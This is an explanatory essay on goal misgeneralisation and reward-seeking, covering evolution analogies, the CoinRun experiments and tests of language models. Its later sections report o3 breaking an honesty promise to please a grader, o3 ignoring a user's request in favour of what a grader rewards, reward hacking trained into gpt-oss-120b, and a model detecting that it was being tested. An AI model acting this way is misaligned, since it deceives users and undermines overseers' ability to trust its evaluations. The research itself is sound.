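Robin Dunbar, quoted in Tooby and Cosmides's *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), suggested that varied social behaviour might follow from one deep rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". Tooby and Cosmides instead see people as executing adaptations, which still serve fitness only where the present resembles the past. The two views make different predictions when conditions change. Someone following Dunbar's rule would drop a habit once it stopped helping them raise children, while someone executing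 adaptations would keep it. People who can afford a large family but choose a small one are easier to explain on Tooby and Cosmides's view.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest why natural selection would produce goals that stand in for fitness, such as avoiding pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. It would also need an inborn model of DNA, because early humans could not have learned that genes exist from anything they saw or heard. A child who avoids pain needs neither the calculation nor the model. The best reward for a limited agent often differed from fitness for much the same reason.

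One case can't show how often systems pursue something other than what they were selected for, or what they will pursue instead. It is relevant to machine learning only to the extent that training resembles evolution.

### What reward does to a policy

Alex Turner makes a second argument, that reward is not the optimisation target in reinforcement learning. The forum post *Two notions of a goal* discusses his view. In policy-gradient training, the return scales the updates to the policy's weights, but the policy often never receives the reward as an input. Reward therefore determines which tendencies grow stronger. This does not establish whether the policy represents or seeks reward.

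Suppose someone trains a robot to put cans in a bin, and presses a reward button each time it succeeds. Two quite different robots could come out of this training:

| Situation | Robot that pursues binned cans | Robot that pursues reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Bins the can | Bins the can |
| Someone has disconnected the button | Bins the can | Has no reason to bin it |
| The button is within the robot's reach | Bins the can | Presses the button |

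Selecting for high reward doesn't favour the second robot, because it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. On Turner's account, the first robot is more likely, because reward strengthens what the robot was already doing, and a robot that has never considered the button has no tendency to press it. If it presses the button by accident during training, though, reward will strengthen that too.

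Some learning algorithms provably find the policy with the highest return, but the proofs usually assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. No robot can do that in a large world, and one that tried would soon wreck itself. The proofs therefore don't settle the matter in favour of the second robot.

The argument also assumes that the learner learns about reward only late in training. This is plausible for a robot that starts from random weights, but a language model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. It can already generate reasoning like "the grader probably checks for this", and reinforcement learning can then strengthen that reasoning along with the answer. Turner has since accepted this point.

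Some agents, like the bird that planned its search for worms, choose their actions by predicted reward. Such an agent is designed to pursue reward, or at least its prediction of reward. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training doesn't determine what the agent will predict in situations the training didn't cover. In one of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. A planner that had learned to predict reward from button presses would keep pressing after somebody cut the wire. In this example, the delay helps show that the reward depends on the lamp, because the reward arrives with the light and not with the press. Many features of a real task occur together, so their timing can't show which one the reward depends on.

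It also matters whether the agent is still learning. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes agents whose training has stopped, which only act, from continual learners such as people, who act and learn at the same time. If the wire were cut, a continual learner would press the button less and less, because pressing it would no longer produce reward.

### Where the analogy is weak

Evolution selects genomes, whereas gradient descent changes the weights of the policy directly. Each genome specifies a brain that will learn, but what an animal learns is mostly lost when it dies. Hubinger and colleagues similarly note that evolution had to specify the brain through the "information funnel of DNA", which deep learning doesn't have.

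According to this objection, training a network is more like one person's lifetime of learning than the evolution of a species, so the human comparison should be between what people value and what their brains reward. *Two notions of a goal* adds that people are born with very few target states, such as suckling, and learn the rest from feedback.

In this comparison, learned goals stay closer to the training signal. People come to value food and company, which their brains reward, whereas a wish for a small family limits reproduction. Even so, most people who love their friends would not trade them for a device that produced the same signal in the brain, so they seem to value what brought the reward more than the reward itself.

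Critics of the analogy often cite Quintin Pope, usually his essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), but that essay disputes a different argument, about sudden jumps in ability. According to that argument, evolution built human minds that then gained abilities far faster than evolution could add them, so training will likewise build some inner process that gains abilities faster than training can add them. A system's goals can differ from what it was selected for without any such jump, so Pope could be entirely right without refuting the two-premise argument.

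*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that Pope's standard of evidence would rule out most arguments that predict one case from similar ones, because it treats a case as useless once we can explain it by a mechanism that doesn't carry over to AI. This is a fair objection to ignoring evolution completely, but a known difference in mechanism is still a good reason to give evolution less weight.

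Nobody now needs evolution to show that the gap is possible, because researchers have produced it with gradient descent.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers moved it to random places the agent could reach.

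The agent generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles, so its skill had transferred to the new levels, but reaching the coin had apparently not been its goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralisation. The failure differs from reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a faulty measure, because here the measure was sound and the agent scored badly.

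More training of the same kind doesn't seem to help. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps did only 3.63% better than the baseline, and even that gain may come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Moving the coin during training helps a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues scattered the coins over the last fifth of each level, and their agent then went for coins anywhere.

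Langosco and colleagues also examined what the agent had learned instead. Their learning method trains an actor that chooses moves together with a critic that estimates the value of each situation. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The team then made the end wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through and kept going right every time, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

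A single training run therefore produced two substitutes for the coin, since the actor learned to go right and the critic learned to value being at the wall. The actor didn't even pursue the value estimates that had trained it, which fits Turner's distinction well.

It is less clear that "go right" counts as a goal. Langosco and colleagues propose a test of whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some goal or by a fixed rule for what to do in each situation. In a small grid, the test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-pursuit to a policy that headed for the target's old position, and about 7% to one that had memorised a route and got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds. The team also say that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation, in which a network searches among plans by a standard of its own, so an agent could be running to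 the right out of habit.

Another of their games is closer to the human case, because what the agent pursues in place of the reward is useful for getting it. The agent needs a key to open each chest, and only chests bring reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and twice as many keys as chests in the test. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, though half the keys were worthless. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar game to check that low scores don't come from incompetence. Each level has at most three chests within reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys is competent enough but is collecting the wrong thing.

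### Which substitute an agent learns

The reward alone doesn't determine which substitute goal an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had generalised by colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their own mazes.

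Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Twelve agents learned one goal, and the other 96 learned two in sequence. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 attempts per pair. Training did not require consistent choices in these mazes. But when Brown and Young gave each object a single score, fitted on some of the pairs, the scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the other pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

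Agents also still favoured features of the first goal after a second stage of training in which those features earned nothing. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the second stage strengthened the preference for red and the agent learned less about the new goal's shape. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. By contrast, the inherited goals of Ackley and Littman's creatures drifted once selection stopped preserving them.

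If this finding holds for larger systems, nobody can infer a system's goals from its last reward function alone. The finding is relevant to language models because developers train them in several stages, but the networks tested were small and saw only pictures of mazes.

### Tests on language models

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) put a language-model agent in similar grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. But objects that merely looked like goals influenced it, even when they were useless and earned no reward. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a model can acquire an unintended goal from its training text rather than from reward.

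It is harder to find out whether a language model pursues the reward itself. A model trying to help the user and one trying to get a high mark from the grader (the automated process that scores its work) will act alike whenever the grader rewards helpful work. Telling the model that the grader rewards something else doesn't settle the question, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. In one example, GPT-5.5 concluded from the contrast between grader and user that it was being tested, and submitted the code that users were supposed to prefer.

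In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested models by changing what they believed. They fine-tuned each model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts about what graders reward. Documents about graders alone were ambiguous, because a model might infer that users like whatever graders like. So the documents also said that users, or OpenAI's leadership, had the opposite preference. A second copy of the model was trained on documents with the two preferences swapped, and the difference between the copies' behaviour showed whose wishes the model followed.

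The team first tried this on three models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

The next tests used an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both saved during reinforcement learning that did not include safety training. In one task, the model could finish its work only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The preferences of OpenAI's leadership were always the opposite of the grader's.

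| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

In both cases, the late version mostly sided with the grader over leadership. It usually broke its promise when leadership wanted honesty and usually kept it when leadership wanted the work finished, so keeping the promise was not evidence that it valued honesty.

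Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' preference for graders over other authorities also tended to rise during training. Their preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to invented documents. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training to hack rewards raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

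Early humans could not pursue genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, whereas a language model has a concept of its grader, and further training seems to have made o3's behaviour depend on it more. The danger is then that a system comes to pursue something close to its selection criterion when that criterion differs from what the designers wanted.

The measure records how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. It doesn't distinguish between valuing approval for its own sake and valuing it as a means to something else, such as avoiding further modification. It also doesn't test the robot's choice between an unrewarded task and a reward with no task. In one o3 transcript, the model faced a similar choice. The user asked for an odd number, but the model saw data indicating that a grader rewarded even ones, and it disregarded the user's request. Højmark and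 colleagues note that they cherry-picked this transcript, so it isn't evidence of how common such choices are.

Evidence from inside models shows more directly whether they represent the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. With Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. That model evidently used the representation to earn reward, which no one has shown for the agent that ran past the coin. This doesn't establish that reward was the model's main goal.

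The o3 versions lacked safety training, and most of the tests involved code, so the percentages may not apply to released models. But safety training might not remove the tendency. A model that correctly predicts what its graders want earns full reward, so training has nothing to correct, and the model may pass tests of its values in the same way. The designer of the bin-filling robot could test it by disconnecting the button and watching what it did, but the equivalent test works on a language model only if the model believes that nobody is grading it.
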